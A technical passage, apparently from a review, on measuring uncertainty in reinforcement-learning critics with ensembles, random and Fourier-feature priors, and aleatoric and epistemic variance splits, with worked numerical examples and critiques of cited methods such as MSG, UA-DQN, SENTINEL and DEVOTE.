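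### How many members, and how strong a prior

A small ensemble gives an imprecise estimate of disagreement. If the members' values are normally distributed, the standard deviation of $K$ of them has a typical relative error of about $1/\sqrt{2(K-1)}$, which is 35% for five members, 16% for 20 and 9% for 64. In the grid problem, larger ensembles solved larger grids, but the benefit levelled off fairly early.

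The benefit of a larger ensemble also depends on the data. In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) studied offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot collect more. Their method, MSG, subtracts a multiple of the ensemble's disagreement from its mean value, so that the actor avoids actions the recordings do not cover. On standard walking and running tasks, whose recordings contain a narrow range of behaviour, going from 4 members to 64 made no noticeable difference. The larger ensemble helped much more in large mazes, where the recordings are more varied. In one maze, where a four-legged robot must get from corner to corner using recordings of it wandering along arbitrary paths, the score rose from 46.8 to 72.6. Training ran at 64% of the speed of a single critic with 4 members and at 11% with 64.

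MSG used neither resampling nor priors, so different starting weights can sometimes be enough. However, Ghasemipour and colleagues multiplied the disagreement by 4 or 8, whichever worked better, so their scores show that disagreement ranked actions usefully, but not that its raw size was right. They also had to penalise unfamiliar actions directly when the recordings came only from experts, because such data contain no bad actions for any member to learn from.

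Adding members to an ensemble cannot make up for data missing from the recordings. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) gives the example of a machine that wears out. If the operator replaces it early to avoid breakdowns, the dataset will contain little information about worn machines, however large it grows.

The prior scale $\beta$ has to suit the task. In the pole task, agents with a small $\beta$ soon settled on standing still, which scores zero. A large $\beta$ lengthened training because the trainable networks had to cancel larger random outputs. The best $\beta$ in the grid problem was 10, although returns there never exceed 0.99. A value tuned for one network design may not suit another, because $\beta$ multiplies the raw output of a random network, and the size of that output depends on the network's design.

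*The Neural Testbed* (2021), a benchmark that scores predictions for several inputs jointly, also found that priors were crucial for improving on plain ensembles. But its priors came from the same process that generated the data, so this result is close to a best case.

### Separate targets for each member

Many ensemble methods train all members towards one shared target, such as the average or the lowest of their values at the next state, which can erase the disagreement. Suppose an action always leads to the same state and gives no reward, and three members estimate that state's value as 4, 8 and 12. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and separate targets, the members learn 3.6, 7.2 and 10.8 for the action, so their disagreement about the next state carries over to the action. With the average as a shared target, all three learn 7.2 and the disagreement about the action is zero, even though the next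 state's value is as uncertain as before.

Zanger, Böhmer and Spaan (2024), in *Diverse Projection Ensembles for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point more generally. When ensemble members share a target, their disagreement measures how well they have fitted it, but the target itself may be wrong. Their method still shares targets, but it also trains an additional estimate to carry errors back from later steps.

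Shared targets cause another problem when they include a penalty for disagreement, as in many offline methods. The penalty is meant to lower the values of uncertain actions, but Ghasemipour and colleagues prove that it can raise them. A neural network may extrapolate with negative weights, so that lowering its value for one state raises its value for another. Suppose two states have disagreements of 1 and 3, and training passes on the second state's value to the first with a weight of −0.5. A shared target passes on the penalty itself, so the first state's total penalty is $1 - 0.5 \times 3 = -0.5$, which is a bonus of 0.5. With separate targets, each member passes on its own value and the method computes the spread afterwards. If the members' deviations in the two states are unrelated, the spread is $\sqrt{1^2 + (0.5 \times 3)^2} \approx 1.8$. The spread is a standard deviation, which can't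 be negative, so this penalty never turns into a bonus.

The proof covers infinitely wide networks, which are easier to analyse. Ghasemipour and colleagues also simulated 1,000 small random problems with linear models, and in 221 of them the shared penalty turned into a bonus for at least one state. They built these problems to show that the reversal can happen, so the figure is weak evidence of how often it happens in practice. The maze results are more convincing. Both shared versions (mean minus standard deviation, and lowest member) failed completely with ensembles of 4 and 64 members, while separate targets, which required changing two lines of code, gave the best results then known.

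The results were less one-sided on the walking tasks. A shared target set to the lowest value in the ensemble did as well as separate targets with 4 members, but with 64 members its scores fell sharply in 7 of 12 settings. Separate targets are the safer default, especially if the disagreement will be used to measure uncertainty after training.

### Making members differ on purpose

If members extrapolate alike, adding more of them doesn't help much. Weng and Li (2023), in *Diverse Priors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced random priors with priors designed to differ as much as possible at the start, and their agents learned classic control problems from less data. EDAC, an offline method that Chenreddy and Delage describe, instead trains the networks with a loss term that penalises two members whose values rise in the same direction as the action changes. The members can still agree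 on recorded actions while disagreeing on nearby ones. However, the designer sets the strength of this term, so part of the disagreement reflects that choice and not the amount of data.

Zanger and colleagues diversify an ensemble by having its critics represent return distributions in different ways. They combine C51-style critics, which learn probabilities for fixed returns, with quantile critics, which learn returns for fixed probabilities. The two kinds of critic extrapolate differently from the same data. The method compares their predicted distributions using the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the average gap between matching quantiles. If one critic gives equal probability to returns of 0 and 10, and another gives equal probability to 2 and 12, the distance is 2. On a suite of 468 small environments and on exploration tasks in a 3D game, the mixed ensembles did better on most tasks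 than existing methods, including some with far more members.

However, the distance can be large even when members agree on the expected return. A member that predicts 0 or 10 with equal probability and one that always predicts 5 have the same Q-value but are a distance of 5 apart. Some disagreement can also remain with unlimited data. In the earlier example of a return that is always 4.6, C51 splits the probability between two bins, which leaves it a distance of 0.2 from a quantile critic that is exactly right. This remaining distance is harmless for exploration if it is small everywhere, but an alarm threshold has to be above it.

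### Dropout and shared networks

Training many critics takes a lot of compute. The oldest substitute that needs less is dropout, which requires training only one network. Dropout switches off a random part of the network's units at each training step. If it stays on after training, repeated runs on the same input give different outputs, and their spread can stand in for the disagreement of an ensemble.

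Osband and colleagues object that this spread need not shrink as data accumulate. They prove that copying the whole dataset any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, so it cannot distinguish one observation from a thousand identical ones. Real data are never exact copies, and they admit the proof is "somewhat contrived". Their second example is harder to dismiss. A linear network with $d$ units, each kept with probability $p$, estimates an average. If the mean of its predictions is $\mu$, their standard deviation is

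$$\sigma = \mu\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{dp}}$$

With 100 units and a dropout rate of $p = 0.5$, the spread is a tenth of the prediction. A value of 10 has a spread of 1 whether the agent has seen five observations or five million, and a value near zero has almost no spread. Tuning the dropout rate to the data can make the spread shrink as data accumulates, though Osband and colleagues note that this doesn't guarantee how fast it shrinks. An ensemble trained without resampling has a milder version of the same fault, because its training doesn't depend on how often an observation was repeated. Dropout remains a common baseline, and Charpentier and colleagues tested it alongside ensembles.

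Ghasemipour and colleagues tried three ways for the members to share most of one network. The first gives each member its own final layer, the second feeds all members' inputs through one network side by side, and the third gives each member small multipliers on shared weights. With 64 members, these ran at 88%, 61% and 29% of the speed of a single critic, respectively, compared with 11% for separate networks. All three were competitive on the simpler walking tasks but failed for most settings in the mazes.

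Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, developed the third idea further. Each layer has one shared weight matrix $W$, and member $k$ adds two vectors, $v_k$ and $s_k$:

$$W_k = W \circ (v_k s_k^\top)$$

The circle means each shared weight is multiplied by the matching entry of $v_k s_k^\top$. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 shared weights, and each member adds 512 numbers. Ten members need 70,656 in total, compared with 655,360 for ten separate layers. The vectors start as random signs, so each member begins with the signs of about half the shared weights flipped.

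On 15 walking and running datasets, the agent averaged 83.6 points, compared with 74.4 for PBRL, a method with separate critics and priors. Each training round took 17.8 seconds for the agent and 103 seconds for PBRL. Part of the speedup came from other changes, such as updating the actor half as often.

These scores are weak evidence for Nguyen and colleagues' claim that the network measures ignorance as well as a real ensemble would. Their paper shows the disagreement itself only on a one-dimensional curve, where it grows outside the training range, and does not include tests on the mazes where the earlier version had failed. The members also share the lowest value among them as a target, and the results depend heavily on the number of members. On one walking dataset, 10 members scored 112.8. With 2 members, the score was 0.19 and the average predicted value rose to $3 \times 10^{11}$.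 With 20, the score was 0.4 and the average fell to $-2 \times 10^{12}$. The lowest of 20 values is typically only slightly further below the mean than the lowest of 10 (about 1.9 standard deviations instead of 1.5), but each new target builds on the last, so the errors compound.

### Gaps between clusters and noise from the priors

In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) found two faults in the standard ensemble with random priors. To show the first, they trained ten-member ensembles on a one-dimensional curve with three tight clusters of data. Both a resampled ensemble and one with ordinary random networks as priors became confident in the gaps between clusters, where their predictions were wrong. The random networks were almost straight lines over the whole range. Two points determine a line, so a trainable network that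 cancels such a prior at two clusters tends to cancel it everywhere between them.

Their replacement is a prior that wiggles at a chosen rate. It adds up many cosine waves with random frequencies $\omega_i$ and random shifts $b_i$:

$$g(x) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{m}}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\cos(\omega_i^\top x + b_i)$$

The frequencies come from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $1/\ell$, where $\ell$ is the length scale. The correlation between the prior's values at two inputs a distance $r$ apart is about $e^{-r^2/2\ell^2}$, which is 0.61 at one length scale, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. The prior's value at a data point is therefore almost no help in predicting its value three length scales away, so the members can disagree there. With this Fourier-feature prior, disagreement in the gaps grew with distance from the data. The curve came from the same family of smooth functions as the prior,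 so this first test favours the prior.

The comparison on eight standard regression datasets is fairer. Diaz-Bone and colleagues sorted each dataset along one input, removed the middle third from training and tested whether ensemble disagreement could identify the removed points. They counted only removed points whose prediction error was larger than 90% of the errors on familiar points.

| Method | AUROC, eight datasets | Correlation with error, eight datasets | Correlation with error, synthetic curve |
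|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled ensemble | 0.734 | 0.304 | 0.410 |
| Ordinary random priors | 0.749 | 0.177 | 0.393 |
| Fourier-feature priors, $\ell = 0.25$ | 0.844 | 0.176 | 0.596 |
| Fourier-feature priors, $\ell = 0.5$ | 0.802 | 0.191 | 0.681 |

The new prior is clearly better at recognising unfamiliar inputs, but on real data the plain resampled ensemble best predicts the size of the error. This is probably because the priors and the networks that cancel them never saw the labels in these tests, so their disagreement could reflect only where the inputs lay, not where the function was hard to fit.

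The second fault appears when such an ensemble learns from bootstrapped targets. Subtracting the prior from both sides of the usual update shows what the trainable network has to fit. In place of the reward $r$ it receives

$$\tilde r = r + \gamma\, g(s',a') - g(s,a)$$

With $r = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, a member whose prior is −2 now and 3 at the next step trains on an effective reward of 5.7. For a member whose prior is 2 now and −1 at the next step, the effective reward is −1.9. The equation is correct, because a network that fitted these rewards perfectly would cancel the prior exactly. But real networks fit imperfectly, and bootstrapping spreads the resulting errors to other states.

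Diaz-Bone and colleagues separate the two jobs by splitting each member into four parts:

$$Q_k(s,a) = b(s,a) + g_k(s,a) + c_k(s,a) + u_k(s,a)$$

The base network $b$, which all members share, learns the ordinary value from the real reward. The corrector $c_k$ learns to output $-g_k$, so the remainder $g_k + c_k$ is near zero where there are data and stays large elsewhere. $u_k$ learns the discounted sum of the remainders at later steps, from the target $\gamma(g_k + c_k + u_k)(s',a')$. If a familiar action leads to an unfamiliar state where two members have remainders of 2 and −2, their $u_k$ for that action will be 1.8 and −1.8. Each part has its own squared-error loss, so the base network can no longer absorb noise from the prior. Given unlimited capacity, networks that minimise the separate losses also minimise the ordinary one.

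To test the separated loss, Diaz-Bone and colleagues took a half-trained agent for the cartpole swing-up task, froze its policy and trained only the critics for two million steps. They tried five length scales with three runs each. The test states came from six starting configurations, such as a balanced pole or a cart pinned to the end of its rail, each with 20 different pole speeds. States in the densest third of the agent's experience counted as familiar and those in the sparsest third as out-of-distribution. They left out the middle third, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart. They took each state's true value to be the average over 16 complete runs from that state.

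At every length scale, the separated loss gave a higher AUROC for out-of-distribution states and a higher correlation between disagreement and value error. Diaz-Bone and colleagues publish these results only as curves, without numbers, so the size of the gain is unclear. Their appendix compares the two losses in detail at $\ell = 1$ for three of the configurations. With the ordinary loss, the disagreement was almost the same at familiar and unfamiliar pole speeds, and the predicted values were slightly too high. With the separated loss, the disagreement was small at familiar speeds and large elsewhere, and the predicted values closely followed the true ones where the agent had experience. Both versions predicted poorly in parts of the unfamiliar region, and the true value sometimes lay well outside one standard deviation. On a simulated running robot with more joints, the separated loss improved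 both measures only for length scales of 2.5 and above.

These tests would not reveal one limitation of the design, because the simulators are deterministic. Every member shares the same base network, and the correctors learn a target that contains no reward, so the disagreement shows which states the data cover but not how much noise remains in the average reward there. In the earlier example with nine noisy rewards, the disagreement would include the 0.01 that came from the priors but not the 0.09 from noise.

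DEVOTE, the exploration agent built on these parts, sums the absolute values of the remainders so that positive and negative ones at successive steps cannot cancel. It also partly resets two of its networks at intervals to keep them adaptable. Compared with four other agents, it explored the most in two of three tasks without rewards and tied for first in the third. It also earned the highest return in two robot tasks. The length scale needed tuning for each environment, with 1 working best in a small maze and 7.5 for the running robot. A designer can choose this value when the inputs are positions and speeds, but the choice is much harder for camera images because pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar two situations are. Diaz-Bone and colleagues leave visual inputs to future work.

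## Splitting the total into two numbers at inference time

After training, an agent can run every ensemble member on its current state and the action it is about to take. If there are $K$ members and each outputs $N$ quantiles of the return, this gives a table with one row per member and one column per quantile. The spread along a row is the randomness that one member predicts, and the spread down a column is the members' disagreement about one quantile. Researchers use at least three conventions for turning this table into one aleatoric and one epistemic number, which can give very different results for the same table.

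Before the total is split, each column must hold the same quantile level for every ensemble member. An IQN critic normally draws its quantile levels at random, so all members need to share one draw. Otherwise, differences between levels will look like disagreement between members. A quantile critic's outputs can also be out of order, especially in unfamiliar states, and sorting each row fixes this.

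### Two ways to divide the same variance

Let $y_{k,i}$ be quantile $i$ according to member $k$. The total uncertainty is the variance of all the entries around their overall mean. To split it by column, write each entry's distance from the overall mean as its distance from its column's average, plus that average's distance from the overall mean. Squaring the sum produces a cross term, which averages to zero because the distances within a column cancel. What remains is the law of total variance:

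$$\mathrm{Var}_{k,i}(y) = \mathrm{Var}_i\big(\mathbb{E}_k[y_{k,i}]\big) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[\mathrm{Var}_k(y_{k,i})\big]$$

Clements and colleagues take the variance of the column averages as aleatoric uncertainty and the average variance within columns as epistemic uncertainty. The same derivation works by row:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{k,i}(y) = \mathbb{E}_k\big[\mathrm{Var}_i(y_{k,i})\big] + \mathrm{Var}_k\big(\mathbb{E}_i[y_{k,i}]\big)$$

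This is the usual Bayesian split. Aleatoric uncertainty is the average of the variances that the members predict, and epistemic uncertainty is the variance of their means. The Beta example at the start used this split, with each possible value of $p$ as one member. Ensemble Quantile Networks (EQN), which Hoel and colleagues developed for their simulated truck, computes aleatoric uncertainty from the column split and epistemic uncertainty from the row split.

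Suppose one ensemble member predicts returns of 0 or 10 and another predicts 4 or 6, each with equal probability. The overall mean is 5 and the total variance is $(25 + 25 + 1 + 1)/4 = 13$. Put each member in a row, with the lower returns in one column and the higher returns in the other. The column means are 2 and 8, which have a variance of 9, and the variance within each column is 4. The row variances are 25 and 1, which average 13, and both row means are 5, so their variance is 0. EQN uses the variance of the column means as the aleatoric estimate and the variance of the row means as the epistemic estimate, so it gives 9 and 0 and omits the remaining 4 of the total variance.

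The same four returns can also form other tables, always with a total of 13:

| Members' quantiles | Column split (aleatoric / epistemic) | Row split | EQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 10) and (4, 6) | 9 / 4 | 13 / 0 | 9 / 0 |
| (0, 6) and (4, 10) | 9 / 4 | 9 / 4 | 9 / 4 |
| (0, 4) and (6, 10) | 4 / 9 | 4 / 9 | 4 / 9 |

The conventions agree whenever one member's prediction is a shifted copy of the other's. They differ for (0, 10) and (4, 6), which have the same mean but different spreads. The total has three parts: the variance of the column averages (here 9), the variance of the row averages (0), and a remainder (4) that measures how much the predicted distributions differ in shape. The column split counts the remainder as epistemic, the row split counts it as aleatoric, and EQN leaves it out.

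If every member has a Gaussian head, the remainder is the variance of the predicted standard deviations. In this example, the members predict standard deviations of 5 and 1, which have a mean of 3 and a variance of 4. The column split's aleatoric number is $3^2 = 9$, and the row split's is the average of $5^2$ and $1^2$, which is 13.

### Which split for which use

For an agent that only maximizes average return, the row split's epistemic number is the relevant one because it is the variance of the members' Q-values. Both members above estimate the action's value as 5, so learning which one is right about the risk would not change the agent's choice.

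The column split is better for an alarm for unfamiliar situations, which should respond to any disagreement between members. Suppose that nine of EQN's ten members predict a return of exactly 0 for some manoeuvre, and the tenth predicts −10 or 10 with equal probability. All ten means are 0. EQN gives an aleatoric variance of 1 and an epistemic variance of 0, so Hoel and colleagues' limits on the two numbers would probably allow the manoeuvre. The row split gives 10 and 0, which at least shows a large risk. The column split gives 1 and 9, which correctly shows that the members disagree.

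The row split also does badly with untrained networks, whose outputs are more or less unrelated random numbers and so vary along the row as well as between networks. With 50 independent outputs per network and a large ensemble, the row split would class 98% of the variance as aleatoric. Clements and colleagues checked this case for their own definition, which makes all uncertainty epistemic when there are no data and all of it aleatoric when data are unlimited.

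The drawback of the column split is that noise affects it more. Estimating the 5% quantile of a bell curve to a given precision takes about 4.5 times as many samples as estimating its mean, so members can still disagree about the tails of a familiar but noisy action. The effect is larger still for payoffs of 0 or 1, because a small change in $p$ moves some quantiles all the way from 0 to 1. For the Beta(2,2) belief from the start, the row split gave 0.20 aleatoric and 0.05 epistemic, while the column split gives about 0.12 and 0.13. After 36 more trials, the row split's epistemic number has fallen to 0.006, but the column split's is still about 0.044. An alarm threshold that suits one split will therefore not suit the other.

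The two aleatoric numbers correspond to two ways of merging forecasts that statisticians have long compared. Pooling gives each member's distribution equal weight, so (0, 10) and (4, 6) become four equally likely returns. Averaging the quantiles gives 2 or 8. *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (2022) reports that both methods give the same mean and that averaging quantiles never gives the larger variance. The difference in variance is exactly the column split's epistemic number. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) extends this ordering to other measures of dispersion, under a condition that occasionally fails. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review, attributes the pool's extra width to disagreement about the mean, but disagreement about the spread is enough, as in the example, where both members have a mean of 5.

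Averaging quantiles has often produced better forecasts than pooling. The review cites work by Busetti in which averaging did better when individual forecasts had large biases, which makes sense because those biases widen the pooled distribution. Pooling may still suit a cautious agent better, because averaging can leave out the lowest returns. If either member could be right, a return of 0 has a probability of 25%, but the lowest averaged quantile is 2.

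*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) uses a fourth combination in a power-grid agent that controls generators, batteries and transformers. The agent has an ensemble of IQN critics that also uses dropout. The method finds the distribution closest to all the members' predictions under a squared Wasserstein distance. For returns, which are single numbers, this is the quantile average. The epistemic number is the members' average squared distance from that distribution, the same as in the column split. The aleatoric number is the average variance from the row split. For members that predict (0, 10) and (4, 6), the aleatoric number is 13 and the epistemic number is 4. These add up to 17, although the total is 13, because disagreement about shape is counted in both numbers.

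The two numbers need not add up to the total, because Zhang defines each uncertainty as the distance to the nearest case that has none of it. This is not a mistake in the proofs, but it means that readers should not treat the numbers as shares of a total. The training loss also rewards ensemble members for predicting different means on the training data, so some of their disagreement reflects the strength of that reward.

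### Two networks instead of a large ensemble

Both splits average over members, so in principle they need a large ensemble. Clements and colleagues derive estimators for the column split that need only two networks, A and B:

$$\tilde\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[(y_{A,i} - y_{B,i})^2\big] \qquad \tilde\sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}} = \mathrm{Cov}_i(y_{A,i},\, y_{B,i})$$

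For two networks that output (0, 10) and (4, 6), both squared differences are 16, and half their mean gives an epistemic estimate of 8. The networks' deviations from their own means are (−5, 5) and (−1, 1), so the covariance, which is the aleatoric estimate, is $(5 + 5)/2 = 5$. The column split of the same table gave 4 epistemic and 9 aleatoric.

The results differ because the column split treats the two networks as the only possibilities, while the estimators treat them as a sample of all the networks that training could have produced. Suppose training produces (0, 10) or (4, 6) with equal probability. The column split over all possible networks is then 9 aleatoric and 4 epistemic. Two independent training runs give the following estimates:

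| Result of the two runs | Probability | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both (0, 10) | 1/4 | 25 | 0 |
| Both (4, 6) | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 5 | 8 |
| Average | | 9 | 4 |

The estimators are therefore unbiased, meaning they are correct on average over repeated draws. The variance of a single network's quantiles is either 25 or 1, which averages 13 and so overestimates the true value of 9. If each output is the true quantile plus an error specific to that network, the errors add to the variance of one network's outputs. On average they do not change the covariance between the two networks' outputs, because A's errors are unrelated to B's.

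However, whether the single-network variance is biased depends on the definition. In the Beta example, the variance of the payoff averages 0.20 over the agent's beliefs. The row split gives this value, while the column split gives 0.12, which is too low. The covariance is the better estimate of randomness when the networks differ because of training errors, which probably account for most of the difference between critics early in training. If the networks instead represent hypotheses that could each be true, the average variance is better because it gives the riskier hypothesis its full weight.

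An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one case. In the example, the epistemic estimate is always 0 or 8, although the correct value is 4. Clements and colleagues prove that this scatter vanishes as the number of quantiles grows, but only if the errors in a network's outputs are uncorrelated. They acknowledge that a network might overestimate all its quantiles at once, and that if both networks do this, the epistemic estimate will probably be too low. To see how much this matters, they compared one network with 20 outputs against an ensemble of 20 networks on a toy problem. With 10 units per hidden layer, the single network's outputs were strongly correlated and its uncertainty estimates were poor. With 100 units, its estimates were close to the ensemble's.

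That test used ordinary regression. In a critic, every quantile learns from the same bootstrapped targets, so an inflated value at the next state pushes them all up. If the errors are normally distributed and shift all the quantiles equally, the variance estimate from two networks has a typical relative error of 141%, and about one time in four the estimate is less than a tenth of the correct value. With ten networks, the typical error is 47%. Errors of this size are tolerable for exploration, because the agent makes many choices while its networks keep changing. They are not tolerable for an alarm on a finished agent, because its fixed networks produce the same wrong estimate every time the agent reaches the same state.

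The estimates are unbiased as variances, but their square roots are biased as standard deviations. In the example, the square root of the epistemic estimate averages 1.4 instead of 2. The covariance can be negative if one network outputs its quantiles in the wrong order, as with (0, 10) and (6, 4). Sorting the outputs prevents this. For an ensemble with more than two members, the epistemic number from the column split can be corrected by multiplying it by $K/(K-1)$, which adds 11% for ten members.

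### What the biased estimate cost

Clements and colleagues built these estimators into an agent called UA-DQN (uncertainty-aware DQN). It has a main quantile network and two auxiliary ones, which training pulls towards different random weights so that they differ where data are scarce. For each action, the agent takes the main network's mean $\mu$ and subtracts a penalty for risk. It then draws a random value around the result and takes the action with the highest draw:

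$$\hat Q_a \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu - \lambda\,\tilde\sigma_{\text{aleatoric}},\ \beta\,\tilde\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}}\big)$$

Aleatoric uncertainty therefore always makes an action less attractive. Epistemic uncertainty widens the range of sampled values, so the agent sometimes tries an unfamiliar action with a mediocre mean. All three networks learn from the main network's targets, so the epistemic number covers only uncertainty at the present step, not uncertainty from later steps.

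They tested four agents on their windy cliff task, with 30 training runs each. The ledge returns 4.8 on average and the detour always returns 4, so at $\lambda = 0.5$ a cautious agent should prefer the detour if the standard deviation of the ledge's return exceeds 1.6. An ordinary QR-DQN agent fell most often, because it walked the ledge and also made random exploratory moves. UA-DQN without the penalty ($\lambda = 0$) fell only because it used the ledge. Both cautious versions learned to take the detour, but using a single network's variance instead of the covariance caused the delay and extra falls described earlier.

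A plausible explanation for the delay is that the penalty discourages the agent from trying the detour, even though it is safe. When the agent has barely tried the detour, its quantiles for that action are still mostly error, and a single network's variance counts that error as risk. With the two networks from the example, the penalty is 2.5 if it uses the variance of the network that predicts (0, 10), and 1.1 if it uses the covariance between the two networks' predictions.

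This is good evidence that the choice of estimator changes behaviour, but the grid has only ten cells and every agent solved it quickly. The larger test used MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games, with ten runs per game. UA-DQN scored higher than DQN, QR-DQN and an exploration method based on resampled ensembles. Late in training, it still chose an action other than its highest-rated one 10–20% of the time. But these agents had $\lambda = 0$, so the games tested exploration, not the aleatoric estimate.

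### Combining the two again for cautious decisions

An agent that wants to avoid bad outcomes may need only one number, an estimate of how bad things could get, whether from bad luck or from a wrong model. Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2021) argue in *SENTINEL* that adding separate risk scores is the wrong way to estimate this, and they propose a composite risk instead. The agent first computes the CVaR of each ensemble member's return distribution, meaning the average of its worst outcomes. It then takes the CVaR of those values across members, so that it plans for the worst outcomes under the most pessimistic members.

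Suppose four members estimate an action's CVaR as 4, 4, 4 and −8. Averaging gives 1, while a composite risk that uses only the worst quarter of members gives −8. If all four estimate another action's CVaR as 0, an agent that averages will choose the first action, and one that uses the composite risk will avoid it.

Eriksson and colleagues prove that their additive formula is the same as the composite formula when the composite takes an ordinary average over members, so the additive formula cannot give extra weight to pessimistic members. They also simulated 100 Gaussian return distributions, whose true combined CVaR they could compute directly. The additive formula always underestimated the risk, while the composite formula came closer to the true value, especially for the rarest outcomes.

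They then tested their method in a motorway simulator with five lanes and ten other cars. Each agent trained 20 times for 100,000 steps.

| Agent | Crashes during training (± standard error) |
|---|---|
| Four C51 critics, composite risk | 341 ± 44 |
| Four C51 critics, no caution | 617 ± 100 |
| Four C51 critics, additive risk | 646 ± 128 |
| One C51 critic, no caution | 840 ± 150 |
| UA-DQN | 1,061 ± 14 |

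The three agents with four critics give the most informative comparison. Composite risk nearly halved the number of crashes and gave the highest average return. Additive risk did no better than ignoring risk. The comparison with UA-DQN is less informative because that agent has a different kind of critic and deliberately explores unfamiliar actions, which leads to crashes. Eriksson and colleagues describe UA-DQN as using a weighted sum of the two variances, but the 2020 version subtracts only the aleatoric part.

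The theorem also applies to only one definition of additive risk, which does not penalize disagreement between members. A designer could instead subtract half the members' standard deviation from their average CVaR. In the four-member example this gives $1 - 0.5 \times 5.2 = -1.6$, and the agent would avoid the risky action without any composite formula. The composite agent may also have crashed less because it was more cautious overall. If so, an additive agent with a stricter setting might match it.

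SENTINEL is also designed to give less weight to members whose distributions are far from the ensemble's average (although the printed formula has the opposite sign). This protects the agent from a badly trained member, but it works against SENTINEL's purpose, because in an unfamiliar situation the outlier may be the only member that predicts the danger.

Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis (2023), in *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Exploration*, also object to adding the two uncertainties, but for a different reason. Epistemic uncertainty shrinks during training while aleatoric uncertainty doesn't, so the aleatoric term comes to dominate a weighted sum. Their critic represents the return as a mixture of five Gaussians with uncertain parameters. It summarises the probability distribution over those parameters and feeds the summary into the return distribution, whose variance then reflects both uncertainties.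 The agent takes the action whose mean return minus variance is highest.

Over ten runs each on two Atari games and a driving simulator, this agent earned more reward than three others that used epistemic uncertainty, aleatoric uncertainty or a sum of the two. Those agents also differed in their networks and training, so the experiment does not show that joint estimation caused the gain.

The decision rule can choose an action that is worse in every outcome, which is a serious flaw. An action that returns 1 or 11 with equal probability has a mean of 6 and a variance of 25, so it scores 6 − 25 = −19, below an action that always returns 0. Multiplying all rewards by a constant can also change the choice, because the variance grows with the square of the constant. CVaR has neither problem, which is one reason Eriksson and colleagues preferred it. The decision rule also penalises unfamiliar actions,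 which is odd for an exploration method.

The case for a composite risk measure is convincing where the agent only has to choose a cautious action, but an operator cannot tell from a single number whether more data would help. A designer can compute both the composite measure and the separate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties from the same table of quantiles, so the agent can act on the first and still report the other two.

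### Using the split to choose what to relearn

The split can also help during training. DQN-style agents store past transitions and train on them repeatedly, and a common refinement called prioritised experience replay picks transitions with large prediction errors more often. If the outcome is random, however, the errors stay large even when the critic has learned well, and the agent wastes training steps on noise. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses the column split to avoid this.

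They add a term to the epistemic number because members can agree and still be wrong. If all of them start from the same weights, for example, their disagreement is zero whatever the error. For a training target $\Theta$ and an ensemble with an overall mean of $\bar y$, the average squared error over the table is

$$\mathbb{E}_{k,i}\big[(\Theta - y_{k,i})^2\big] = (\Theta - \bar y)^2 + \hat{\mathcal{E}} + \hat{\mathcal{A}}$$

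where $\hat{\mathcal{E}}$ and $\hat{\mathcal{A}}$ are the column split's epistemic and aleatoric numbers. With members (0, 10) and (4, 6) and a target of 9, the terms are 16, 4 and 9, and they add up to 29. The priority of a transition is

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{(\Theta - \bar y)^2 + \hat{\mathcal{E}}}{\hat{\mathcal{A}}}\right)$$

which is 0.59 here. If the aleatoric number were 90 instead of 9, the priority would be only 0.10. The formula comes from a Gaussian model, where it is the amount of information that one more sample gives about an unknown mean. A noisy sample gives less.

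Carrasco-Davis and colleagues first tried this on five slot machines with equal average payoffs but different amounts of noise. Prioritising by error made the agent replay the noisiest machines too often. The new priority did almost as well as one based on the true error of each estimate, which an agent would not normally know. On 57 Atari games, with ten members and three runs per game, the new priority gave a higher median score than error-based priorities. When the researchers changed only the priority, it also beat uniform sampling and the epistemic number alone, so dividing by the aleatoric number matters. The members shared most of one network, and training took 162 hours on average, compared with 149 for a single QR-DQN agent. The advantage may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers tuned a few settings for their own agent but kept the published settings for the older ones.

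The numerator includes noise from the target as well as epistemic uncertainty. Even in a perfectly trained critic, the squared distance to the target equals the aleatoric variance on average, so the numerator never reaches zero for a random outcome. This does little harm in replay, because the ratio then averages 1 for both quiet and noisy transitions. But the numerator would be a poor warning signal, because ordinary bad luck would trigger it. The target also requires the reward and the next state, which the agent learns only after it has acted.

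## Including ignorance about later steps

Local epistemic uncertainty covers only the present step, meaning the reward the action brings and the state it leads to. Value uncertainty covers the expected return, so it also includes ignorance about later steps. It can be high even when local uncertainty is low, for example when an agent knows its present step well but is heading toward states it has never visited.

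The Beta(2,2) payoff from earlier shows the difference. Suppose the agent must first take one step that it knows pays nothing and always leads to the payoff. Its local uncertainty at the first state is 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, however, the first state is worth $0.9p$ and the agent does not know $p$, so the value uncertainty is $0.9^2 \times \mathrm{Var}(p) = 0.81 \times 0.05 = 0.0405$. With ten such steps before the payoff, the value uncertainty at the first state would be about 0.006, or 0.041 if $\gamma$ were 0.99.

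*EUBRL* (2025), an exploration method, defines local uncertainty as the variance of the expected reward and of the expected next state over the agent's beliefs. It proves that the next-state part shrinks no faster than $1/n^2$ and no slower than $1/n$ after $n$ visits. The agent learns predictable transitions faster. For example, after 36 more trials, the variance of $p$ is about 0.001 if all of them succeed, but about 0.006 if half do.

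### An upper bound on value uncertainty

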